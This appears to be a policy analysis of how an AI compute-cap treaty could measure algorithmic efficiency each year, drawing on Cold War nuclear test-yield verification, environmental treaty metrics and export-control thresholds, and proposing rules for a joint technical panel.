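Developers could also improve their training data despite the list. The draft counts data curation and data generation as methods, so the list can cover them. But if filtering web pages is an approved technique, a developer can keep improving its filter without using a technique outside the list. Developers could likewise find better settings for an approved optimiser or combine approved parts in new ways. To prevent this, the list would have to name specific filters and settings, and inspectors would then have to judge many small changes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute claims only that its agreement limits improvements in data quality "to some extent".

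If the list includes only published techniques, companies lose the secret methods they had before the treaty, including their best ones, and monitored runs become less efficient than they were. If companies can add these methods to the list, they have to reveal them, and inspectors need proof that the methods are as old as the companies claim.

The research ban behind the list is also hard to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to track where they work and interview them. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not let inspectors into classified programmes. A small team working on ordinary hardware would also be much harder to detect than a data centre.

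Because of the list, the monitored models that the panel tests are not allowed to contain new methods, so their results could stay flat for years while efficiency improves elsewhere. The panel would therefore need to test models from below the monitoring level and from countries outside the treaty, wherever it can get them.

Even a list that everyone obeys will probably grow, because developers will ask for additions that make permitted models cheaper or safer. The parties could require a measurement for each addition. If retraining shows that a technique saves a third of the compute, they would lower the cap by a third when they approve the technique. Gains from separate techniques don't simply multiply, so the panel should compare the complete recipe with the reference again after every few additions.

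### Detecting a sudden acceleration

An annual estimate could miss a jump for months. In a 2025 paper on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scale could serve as an early warning. In one example, they simulated a decade with 600 AI models and 30 benchmarks. Capabilities rose steadily at first and then faster from a set date, while benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. Each model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then tried to detect the speedup from the scores alone, by fitting a line with one bend to the most capable models and comparing its slope before and after the bend.

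With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within 2 to 3 months if all models sped up. Detection took about four times as long when the noise rose from half to four times the usual level. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was only slightly easier to detect than a doubling.

The method also gave many false alarms. In simulations without acceleration, it wrongly indicated an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If a real doubling is under way in one quarter out of ten, and the panel detects 90% of these doublings, then at the average false alarm rate it would raise 9 correct alarms and about 34 false ones in 100 quarters. About one alarm in five would be real.

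In real data, Ho and colleagues found that growth in the best models' capability sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they were looking for.

Detection would probably take longer under a treaty. The simulation has about 15 new models every three months. If developers completed only 12 monitored runs a year, the panel would wait 15 months to see that many. The signal would also be weaker, because only about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that the best models gain each year come from better methods. If methods began improving twice as fast, the extra 0.3 units a year would take nearly twice as long to detect as an extra 0.55.

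A cap makes the growth in capability that the simulation measures easier to interpret. Today, that growth could speed up because companies spend more on compute. If the largest permitted run stays the same size, faster growth has to come from better methods, data or testing.

An alarm that is wrong four times out of five could justify retesting the models that triggered it on new questions, asking their developers for records and retraining one of them, but not a lasting cut in the cap. Meanwhile, the panel could delay approval of new runs close to the cap for a month or two, which would do little harm if the alarm is false. If retraining confirms the gain, temporarily lowering the cap under the draft's emergency procedure would be reasonable.

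An indexed cap also allows a simpler check. If the index is right, the best model trained at each year's cap should be about as capable as the reference model trained at the starting threshold. Suppose the panel lowers the cap by a factor of 3 but efficiency has improved by a factor of 6. The cap then allows twice as much compute as it should, and the new model would score about 0.12 units higher than the reference model on the scale by Ho and colleagues. One result like this could be noise, but several in the same direction would suggest that the index is wrong.

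The panel could watch for these signs that its figure has gone wrong:

| Sign | Likely explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New models at the cap outperform the reference model | The cap is too high | Retest both on unused questions |
| New models at the cap fall further behind it each year | The cap is too low, or developers are holding back | Retrain one with the panel's own settings |
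| The reference model's own score changes | The questions or test software have changed | Repeat the test under the old conditions |
| Monitored models stop improving while small or foreign ones keep getting better | Developers are using new methods outside monitored runs | Test more models from outside the monitored range |
| One company or country supplies every new efficiency record | Others are hiding results, or the records are false | Repeat part of the training from checkpoints |
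| Declared compute doesn't match the chips' recorded activity | The developer miscounted or left out a stage | Recount before using the model in the index |

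## How earlier treaties settled disputed technical figures

The best-documented dispute over a technical figure in a treaty lasted from 1976 to 1990. The United States and the Soviet Union observed a limit on the size of nuclear tests during those years, while American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it. The accusation depended largely on one correction in a formula, and joint measurements eventually settled most of the argument. Other agreements have avoided such disputes by leaving the judgment to each state, or by writing an uncertain value into the text and accepting the error.

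### How a seismic wave becomes a number of kilotons

In July 1974, President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to a yield, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The choice of 150 was political. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, before his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits. Because designers can't predict a weapon's yield exactly, the parties agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

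Neither side could visit the other's test sites, so each estimated yields from the waves that an explosion sends through the Earth. The Office of Technology Assessment, then the US Congress's research agency for science, described the procedure in its 1988 report *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*. Analysts measure the height of the waves at many distant stations and average the results into a magnitude, which is a logarithmic scale. They correct for the geology of the test site, then convert the magnitude into kilotons with a formula based on explosions of known yield:

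magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + site correction

The US government kept its values of a and b secret. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, published values for Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union held its largest tests under the treaty. In Sykes (1991), *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, a is 4.48 and b is 0.79, with the site correction included. On this curve, a 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 6.20 and a 300-kiloton test about 6.43. A small error in magnitude therefore becomes a large error in yield, much as a small difference in an AI capability score corresponds to a large difference in compute.

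### Why the Nevada formula exaggerated Soviet tests

American analysts knew the yields of their own tests, mostly in Nevada, and of some French tests in the Sahara, so they built their formula on those. But the upper mantle, the layer below the Earth's crust, is unusually hot under Nevada and absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The rock under Kazakhstan is old and cold and transmits the waves well, so the same explosion looks larger there.

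An American test called Longshot had already exposed the problem in 1965. The device exploded under an Alaskan island, where the mantle is also cool. The United States announced a yield of 80 kilotons, but according to van der Vink and Paine, the Nevada formula gave 300.

The Office of Technology Assessment put the difference between the Nevada and Soviet sites at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Using 0.35 and the slope from Sykes's curve, a Soviet test exactly at the limit would have looked like this:

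| Site correction applied | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| None | About 420 kilotons |
| Half of 0.35 | About 250 kilotons |
| All of 0.35 | 150 kilotons |

When both sides began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the "likely" violations that the US government alleged repeatedly from 1981 to 1990.

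Critics of the treaty saw the same correction as far too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* describes it as a way for the Carter administration to avoid challenging the Soviet Union, since tests that had appeared to be around 300 kilotons now counted as legal. The University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's article *nuclear test detection* reports that those who believed the Soviets were cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons, while Sykes and a colleague calculated that the seven largest tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons.

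The physical evidence favoured a larger correction. Soviet tests looked smaller when measured by seismic waves that travel near the surface and mostly bypass the hot mantle. Measurements of heat flow, electrical conductivity and wave speed also suggested that the rock under the western United States was hot. Several government panels of seismologists recommended raising the correction, and officials did so more than once. But almost all this evidence was indirect, and nobody outside the Soviet Union had measured a yield at Shagan River.

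The treaty required each side, after ratification, to give the other the yields and related data for two tests from each geologically distinct testing area, so that analysts could calibrate their formulas. But the US Senate twice failed to complete ratification, and some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The data that might have reassured them would arrive only after they had approved the treaty. The exchange took place in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect. An AI treaty could have the same problem if it required companies to open their training records only after both governments had accepted an efficiency figure.

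### Two kinds of error

For years, American officials told Congress that seismic estimates of nuclear test yields had an uncertainty factor of 2, meaning that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Analysts had first quoted the same factor for 90% confidence. A Pentagon witness warned in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might be as large as 300.

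Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and an equal chance of being measured at 600 or more. If the errors were independent, the chance that two such tests would both look legal was about 1 in 1,600. A state that cheated repeatedly would almost certainly produce at least one suspicious reading.

A wrong site correction shifts every estimate in the same direction, so taking more readings doesn't remove the error. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore distinguished random errors, which a cheating state can't rely on, from systematic errors, which it might exploit if it knew about them and the other side didn't. The Office also noted that about half of all tests held exactly at the limit should read slightly above it. With a site correction smaller than 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests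 since 1974 appeared to exceed 150 kilotons. About as many American tests appeared to exceed that yield when analysts applied the same method to them.

The agency found that monitors could reduce the uncertainty to well below a factor of 2 by combining several kinds of seismic wave, whose random errors are independent. Calibrating the site would remove most of the remaining uncertainty. All the factors below are for 95% confidence, and all except those in the first and last rows are for tests above 50 kilotons.

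| Method | Uncertainty factor | Range for a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of wave, site not calibrated | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Several kinds of wave, site not calibrated | 1.5 to 1.6 | 94 to 240 at the wider factor |
| Several kinds of wave, site calibrated | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| Cable in a hole near the explosive | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| Chemical analysis of the explosion's debris | 1.1 | 136 to 165 |

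Analyzing the debris was the most accurate method, but it required access to the site and could reveal how the weapon worked. A company that opened its training code to a rival government's inspectors would face a similar problem.

### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

The Reagan administration wanted to use the cable method, which it called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the explosive. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The estimate also relies on a formula and on knowledge of the surrounding rock, although officials described the method as a direct measurement. An error of one metre in the distance between cable and explosive changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

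The cable method also couldn't detect a secret test, because the monitoring side had to know the location in advance. Van der Vink and Paine argue that this made it attractive to officials who opposed a complete test ban and wanted to keep negotiators busy with something else. They favour such a ban themselves, which is a reason for some caution about their account of motives. But they quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that some people in the US government regarded the method's limitations as virtues. They also report that in 1987 the White House turned down a proposal for 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union while complaining that seismologists lacked data from there. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had already agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary stations around the Kazakh test site.

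In August and September 1988, the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment. Each exploded one device with an agreed yield between 100 and 150 kilotons at its own site and let the other side measure it with both cables and seismometers. The governments kept the official figures secret, so the results below come from press reports, except for the seismic estimate of the Soviet test.

| Test | Cable measurements | Seismic estimate |
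|---|---|---|
| Nevada, August 1988 | 155 to 163 kilotons | 140 kilotons, according to the Soviet news agency TASS |
| Shagan River, September 1988 | 115 kilotons (American) and 122 (Soviet) | 113 kilotons |

The method that American officials preferred had made an American test appear to violate the treaty, and TASS pointed this out. The State Department had already declared that the test complied. It may well have, since the method's margin of error means that a test of 140 or 150 could produce a reading of 163.

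In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) calculated the seismic figure for the Soviet test from curves they had derived beforehand. They gave it an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at 68% confidence, or about 1.6 at 95%, so agreement to within 10% was partly luck. It was still strong evidence against a site correction that was wrong by half, which would have given a figure of nearly 190.

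In 1989 Soviet scientists also published yields for many older tests. To check them, Sykes fitted a second curve without the Soviet yields from Shagan River, using explosions elsewhere whose yields had been announced and adjusting for geology. The published Soviet figures fell very close to this curve, which differed very little from the curve given earlier that includes them. He also found that a single correction didn't suit all of Shagan River, because magnitudes for the same yield were about 0.15 units lower in its northeast than in its southwest, enough to change a yield estimate by a factor of 1.5.

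His revised estimates were above the 150-kiloton limit for five tests between 1976 and mid-1988, with the largest at 170 kilotons. All were consistent with compliance, though he couldn't rule out that the Soviet Union had exceeded the limit by 10%. He could have recognised a test of more than about 190 kilotons as a clear violation.

A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to measure the other's tests. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it provided for seismic and cable measurements of large tests and for an exchange of data, the first time the two countries had agreed to share information about their testing programmes. The seismic provisions applied to tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and ratification followed in December. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test in October,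 so the United States never used its new rights to measure a Soviet test.

The Center credits the joint experiment with making ratification possible. It helped that two independent methods produced similar results and that each government had its own people and instruments at the other's site. But relations had also improved by 1990, and it is hard to say how much the measurements would have achieved otherwise. The first Bush administration had already softened the accusation in February, saying only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit.

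### Trial exchanges before the full test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, so its monitors have to detect and identify explosions but don't have to show that an explosion exceeded a certain size. The treaty is not yet in force, but its monitoring network is operating. Much of the preparation took place in the Group of Scientific Experts, which the disarmament conference in Geneva set up in 1976 to work out how countries could share seismic data. Government seismologists from both Cold War blocs took part and reached their conclusions by consensus.

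The group tested its plans in three large trials. In the 1984 trial, 37 countries exchanged measurements from their recordings, such as the arrival times and heights of waves. In 1991 participants also exchanged the recordings themselves, so experts in one country could repeat another's measurements. Four centres processed the data. The third trial, which began in 1995, used a single centre and became the model for the treaty's monitoring system, with 50 main seismic stations and 120 supporting ones.

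The treaty's data centre publishes each event's location and magnitude with error ranges, but leaves each state to judge whether the event was a nuclear explosion. This makes the data easier to accept, because no government has to accept the centre's ruling as well, but it also leaves room for disagreement. After North Korea's largest test in 2017, published estimates of the yield ranged from about 50 to 250 kilotons, although analysts could use much the same recordings. Nobody had calibrated the North Korean site with an explosion of known yield.

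States can't each decide the final figure for an efficiency index, because every party has to apply the same compute threshold. But governments could copy the trials by having American and Chinese experts test the same openly released models and count the compute of the same training runs before agreeing on a treaty. The experts would discover most of their differences in software, scoring and counting rules while no threshold depended on the result.

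### Uncertain values in environmental treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that destroy the ozone layer. Some do far more damage than others, so the treaty assigns each gas an ozone-depletion potential, which is the damage a kilogram of it does compared with a kilogram of CFC-11, once a common industrial gas. Each country multiplies its production of each gas by that gas's potential and adds up the results within each group of gases.

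The annex describes its values as estimates that the parties will review and revise periodically. The parties can change the values by consensus or, as a last resort, by a qualified majority, on the basis of regular scientific assessments. In practice they have tolerated large errors. The annex gives 10 for halon-1301 and 3 for halon-1211, two fire-extinguishing gases, while the international scientific assessment of 2010 estimated about 16 and 8. These errors mattered little because the treaty limits halons separately from CFCs and phases out both. When production of a gas has to fall to zero, the value assigned to it makes hardly any difference. Similar errors would matter more for a compute threshold that is meant to stay above zero.

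Climate agreements use a similar number, the global-warming potential, to compare other greenhouse gases with carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, estimated in 1995 that a tonne of methane warms the planet as much as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years. Over 20 years the figure was 56, because methane breaks down quickly. Physics can't determine which period is right. The parties to the Kyoto Protocol chose 100 years and accepted the IPCC's values, which had a typical uncertainty of ±35%.

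The parties to the Kyoto Protocol agreed that any revision would apply only to later commitment periods, so a country couldn't miss its target because scientists had changed an estimate. A tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the first period, which ran from 2008 to 2012, and as 25 in the second. Under the Paris Agreement it counts as 28. These corrections are small compared with how far a compute threshold would drift if it were frozen for as long.

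The division of work is more useful to an AI treaty than the freeze. Diplomats chose the time period, which was a matter of priorities, and scientists calculated the resulting values. The parties to an AI treaty could likewise negotiate the reference tasks and the required score, and leave the technical panel to measure how much compute it takes to reach that score.

### Computer limits that kept rising

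During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of powerful computers to the Soviet bloc and China, and the US kept limits afterwards. In the 1990s it measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which exporters calculated from a machine's specifications with a published formula. The figure was easy to check, but as ordinary computers became faster, a given score soon stopped identifying a powerful machine. The table gives the MTOPS level above which exporters needed a licence to sell to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China.

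| Announced | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From July 1999 to January 2002, the limit roughly tripled each year. A Stanford University study that helped shape the 1995 limit had argued that such a limit works only while important military uses require more performance than widely sold machines provide. Congress's auditors found in 2000 that the system was already ineffective because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers together.

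The unit of measurement also failed. In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a measure that counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, which suited the scientific supercomputers of the time. AI chips mostly calculate with much shorter numbers, so the measure largely missed what made them valuable. New rules in October 2022 counted calculations on shorter numbers and added a test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections that stayed within the rules. In October 2023 the US government dropped connection speed from its test and added a measure of performance relative to chip area.

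The countries subject to these controls had never agreed to them, so nobody needed a figure that both sides would accept. But once a limit depends on a particular measure, engineers design for that measure. The same applies to a treaty between rivals, so the treaty needs a quick way to change the formula as well as the numerical limit.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A nuclear explosion releases a certain amount of energy whether or not anyone measures it well, so better instruments and calibration brought the two countries' estimates closer together. A kiloton is 10^12 calories of energy released promptly, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that "promptly" had no generally accepted definition, but this could make the countries' figures differ only slightly. Algorithmic efficiency, by contrast, has no numerical value until the parties choose the tasks, the score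 and the reference method, so two honest laboratories that chose differently could get different results even if both measured perfectly.

Once those choices are fixed, part of the problem resembles the nuclear one, because a developer can know almost exactly how much compute a training run used. The parties could therefore hold their own joint experiment, in which each side trains several models with a known amount of compute and the other estimates that amount from the finished models and the kind of information companies normally publish. Comparing the estimates with the true figures would show how far to trust the compute estimates used in studies of published models, and whether they tend to be too high or too low.

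A calibration for algorithmic efficiency wouldn't last as long as the seismic one. The rock under Kazakhstan stays the same for millions of years, so the 1988 measurements also helped analysts reinterpret tests from the 1970s. A new training method can change how results depend on compute, so a correction based on last year's models may be wrong for this year's.

States can also influence efficiency figures more easily than seismic ones. The main way to disguise a nuclear test was to explode the device in a large underground cavity, which could shrink the seismic signal about 70-fold. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, fully muffling a test in salt requires a cavity with a radius of at least 25 metres times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, or 133 metres for 150 kilotons. The largest cavity that could reasonably stay open would hide only about 10 kilotons. No comparable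 physical limit prevents a company from keeping an efficient method secret or tuning a model badly before a test.

The errors in estimates of algorithmic progress are also larger. An uncertainty factor of 2 kept the test ban treaty in dispute for more than a decade. Anson Ho's 80% range for algorithmic progress extends a factor of 5 in either direction after one year. If the same unknown rate continued for two years, the range would extend to a factor of 25.

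Delay also did much less harm in the nuclear case. The 150-kiloton limit stayed just as strict while the two governments argued from 1976 to 1990. If efficiency tripled each year, a fixed compute threshold would loosen by a factor of nearly 5 million over the same period.

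## Building a technical panel that rivals would accept

A technical panel for an AI treaty would need to produce a usable figure every year, and the United States and China would have to accept a lower cap almost every time. The panel's rules therefore have to work even when the two sides' experts disagree.

### A narrow mandate

The treaty could require the panel to produce a single figure, a range, or measurements for a formula the governments fixed in advance. With a single figure, the experts have to decide how cautious to be, and a government that dislikes the result can accuse them of making policy. A range leaves that decision to the governments, who would then bargain over it every year. Anson Ho's range of 2 to 50 allows caps that differ 25-fold after one year. A formula such as the 80th-percentile rule in the indexing clause avoids both problems, because the governments choose their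 level of caution once, before they know whom it will favour.

A broad scientific mandate is hard to keep free of politics. The United Nations gave its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate", but *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that any judgment about what counts as a risk or an opportunity rests on political assumptions. *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects even to the definition of AI that the panel's experts agreed on, because that definition leaves out the people who design and train the systems.

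An efficiency panel can avoid some of this by not judging whether models are dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. The panel only needs to know whether a model reached the reference score and how many operations its training took, so it doesn't have to interpret a pass.

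This also makes disagreements easier to trace. Suppose that when the treaty starts, the smallest training run to have reached the reference level used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A year later, American experts report a threefold efficiency gain and Chinese experts a 20-fold one. The American figure is based on a run of 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The Chinese figure is based on a run of 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which the Americans reject because they suspect that its developer trained on leaked test questions. The two sides then disagree about a single model, which they can retest on new questions.

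### Who does the measuring

Government experts can get access to their own companies' methods, and governments are more likely to accept results that their own people helped produce. But these experts may be acting under instructions. Neutral experts are more independent, but they have less access to companies' methods and less computing power. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the UN panel found that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries. The panel also warned that many countries can't evaluate the most advanced systems independently.

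The best arrangement is probably three teams, one American, one Chinese and one neutral, that follow the same protocol and report separately. The neutral team would need its own budget and chips. Each government could strike names from a long list of candidates for the neutral team, and those who remained could serve a single fixed term.

A renewable term would be a mistake, because an official who hopes for a second term has a reason not to upset the states that vote on it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same main thresholds as the MIRI draft. It has a council of states appoint the head of the technical staff for four years, and the council can renew the appointment once or recall the head by a two-thirds vote.

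The retraining programme described earlier would use roughly 200 H100s for three months, and their location could cause problems. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Chinese experts used a shared facility in a third country, the panel might need an exemption from such rules.

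### Secrecy

To prove that it trained a model efficiently, a company has to show its training code, data and logs, which are among its most valuable secrets. The records of a military programme could also reveal how many chips it has and what it is training. Scher and colleagues list the risk that verification might leak sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement.

Even the panel's published figure can reveal information about a company's research. If the index jumps in a year when only one company released an unusually capable small model, its rivals learn that a large saving in compute is possible and who has probably found it.

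Under the MIRI draft, the technical body passes everything it receives to both governments. The If Anyone Builds It draft protects companies better. Its agency keeps information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation, and its staff see training data only under supervision, with access logs and safeguards against copying. But neither government can check the figure without seeing the evidence.

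A middle course would let American and Chinese observers watch the test and the count of operations, while only neutral staff read the code. The company could also deposit a cryptographic hash of its code and model, which is a short string of characters calculated from the files. In practice, nobody can alter the files without changing the string, and the string by itself doesn't reveal what the files contain. If a dispute broke out two years later, inspectors could use the hash to confirm that the company was showing them the code and model it had used in the test.

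The panel can't hide that an efficiency gain exists, because the new cap depends on it. But the panel can make the gain's source harder to identify by publishing once a year and rounding the figure, so that one company's 1.2-fold improvement doesn't stand out.

### One figure, two different effects

Suppose that during the treaty's first year, methods become 3 times as efficient in country A and 12 times as efficient in country B, which keeps its methods secret. The cap starts at 10^24 FLOP. The last two columns show how much compute each country's largest legal run would have needed with the methods available when the treaty began.

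| Panel's figure | New cap | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, because B hides its gain | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |
| 12, because B proves its gain | 8.3 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 |

Under the draft annex, 12 is the correct figure because the most efficient developer anywhere sets the index. But compared with the start, A's largest permitted run would have a quarter of the effective compute, while B's would have the same amount. A would probably demand B's methods in exchange, and sharing them would spread the techniques that make the cap harder to enforce. B has little reason to come forward, since proving the figure would cut its own cap by three quarters and reveal to A that a better method exists.

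More chips still help under a cap, because it limits the size of each training run and not the number of runs. A country with five times its rival's computing power, which is roughly the American lead over China in the UN panel's figures, can train five times as many models at the limit, run more experiments and serve more users. But it can't combine its chips for one much larger run, so a cap removes much of the advantage of having more chips without removing the advantage of better methods. The United States clearly has more chips, but outsiders can't tell which country's companies have the better secret methods, so it is unclear which government would lose more from a high figure.

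### Getting from three estimates to one

Suppose the American team estimates a gain of 3, the neutral team 6 and the Chinese team 20, and the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP. (The American and Chinese figures could just as well be the other way round.)

| Rule | Figure | Cap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | None until the teams agree | Depends on the fallback rule |
| Median | 6 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
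| Geometric mean | 7.1 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Final offer, with the neutral team as arbitrator | 3 | 3.3 × 10^23 |

Requiring consensus lets either side block agreement if it prefers the fallback, and it also favours cautious statements. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN panel, said it deliberately included only findings with broad scientific agreement, The National reported. That is sensible in a survey of the evidence, but a cautious figure in an efficiency index would be a low one, which leaves the cap too high. The half-correction that American seismologists agreed on in 1977 was a similar compromise. Consensus is more useful for the test protocol, which the teams can settle before anyone knows the results.

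The median, as noted earlier, removes most of the reward for exaggeration. It also limits the neutral team's influence. If the American and Chinese teams reported 3 and 4 and the neutral team reported 20, the median would be 4, so even a large mistake by the neutral team would have little effect when the two rivals roughly agreed.

The median's weakness is that the neutral estimate becomes the treaty's figure whenever the two national estimates fall on opposite sides of it. A government that wants to influence the index would therefore do better to influence the neutral team than to distort its own estimate, which is why the appointment rules matter so much. The median also can't prevent a loose cap if both governments want one. If each reported 2 while the neutral team found 10, the figure would be 2. But two governments that agreed to do this could probably amend the treaty anyway.

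In final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for salary disputes, each side submits one figure and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. If the arbitrator believes the answer is 6, the American figure of 3 wins because it is off by a factor of 2, while the Chinese figure of 20 is off by a factor of 3.3. The Chinese side would have won with an offer of 11. Both sides therefore have a reason to move towards the arbitrator's view, if they can guess it.

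How far they move depends on how well they can guess. Suppose one side wants the figure as low as possible and the other wants it as high as possible, both on a logarithmic scale. Both expect the logarithm of the arbitrator's estimate to follow a bell curve centred on ln 6, with standard deviation σ. A more extreme offer brings a bigger gain if it wins but is less likely to win. These two effects balance when

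ln(higher offer) − ln(lower offer) = σ × √(2π) ≈ 2.5 × σ

If the arbitrator's estimate typically differs from 6 by a factor of 1.5, then σ = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, and the two sides offer 3.6 and 10. If it typically differs by a factor of 2, they offer 2.5 and 14. So an unpredictable arbitrator does little to bring the two offers together, and one side still gets everything it asked for. With offers of 3.6 and 10, the cap would be either 2.8 × 10^23 or 10^23 FLOP with equal probability, and the losing government could fairly say it had lost by chance.

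Final-offer arbitration suits narrower questions with two possible answers, such as whether the developer of the disputed low-compute model had trained on leaked questions. For the efficiency figure, the median seems best. Under the indexing clause, each team would submit the 80th percentile of its own estimate of the cumulative efficiency gain, and the treaty would use the median of the three submissions.

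### Timetable and publication

A yearly cycle could look like this.

| Month | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The teams agree on new test questions, and developers submit their last compute records for the year |
| 2 to 4 | Each team tests models and retrains the reference recipe |
| 5 | Each team deposits a sealed estimate, then all three exchange results and list the runs they disagree about |
| 6 | Arbitrators decide the disputed runs, the teams correct their estimates for these decisions only, and the panel publishes |
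| 9 | The new threshold applies |

Sealed estimates keep a team from adjusting its figure after seeing the others. But the schedule is slow. By month 9, the newest records are about eight months old, and if efficiency improves 6-fold a year, methods will have become more than three times as efficient by then. The teams could save some time by testing any unusually efficient model as soon as a developer declares it, instead of waiting for month 2.

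The panel should publish all three estimates, the test protocol and the names of the models that determined the result, unless a name would expose a secret programme. This would show which government's team the others had outvoted, which could embarrass that government at home. But it would also let outside researchers notice if one team's errors always favoured its own side. Code, current test questions and individual companies' compute records would stay confidential.

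### The procedure in the MIRI draft

These rules would help little if a government could reject the result, and under the MIRI draft the United States and China can each veto the technical body's proposals. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the agreement's governing council approves it.

Scher and colleagues want this council to start with only the United States and China because those two countries matter most for any AI agreement, and because an agreement is easier to modify when fewer parties have to consent. A two-member council works for changes both governments want, but when they disagree, it favours whichever prefers the existing cap.

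Suppose the technical body discovers a method that makes training six times as efficient and uses its emergency power to lower the cap from 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If one government refuses to approve the change, the cap returns to 10^24 a month later. By then everyone has heard that a better method exists. A developer that knows the method and has about 400 H100s could start a run the day the emergency cap lapses, finish within a month, and legally produce a model that would have taken 6 × 10^24 FLOP with the old methods.

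The If Anyone Builds It draft also has the 30-day limit, but it replaces the vetoes with a vote. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The council spends 24 hours trying to reach consensus on a threshold, then decides by a majority of those present and voting. Since ten members are enough for a quorum, six states could lower the cap against the wishes of both the United States and China. Neither country seems likely to sign a treaty that allows this.

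A workable compromise would keep the vetoes for the starting threshold, the reference tasks and the formula, but not for the annual measurement. The panel's figure would take effect unless both governments rejected it within 30 days. Either government alone could demand a retest, but the new cap would stay in force during it. Both governments would give up some control, but the indexing clause's floor and its limit on yearly reductions would restrict how far a bad figure could lower the cap.

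### Bodies that already exist

No existing organisation does what this panel would have to do.

| Body | Task | Members | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Summarises research for governments | Contributors from 33 countries in 2025 | Reviews other people's studies |
| UN scientific panel | Assesses AI's capabilities, risks and benefits | 40 scientists from 37 countries | Reviews other people's studies |
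| Network of AI safety institutes | Develops and shares tests | Government institutes, without China | Joint tests of models, not of training efficiency |
| US-China AI dialogue | Discusses risks and benefits | The two governments | None so far |

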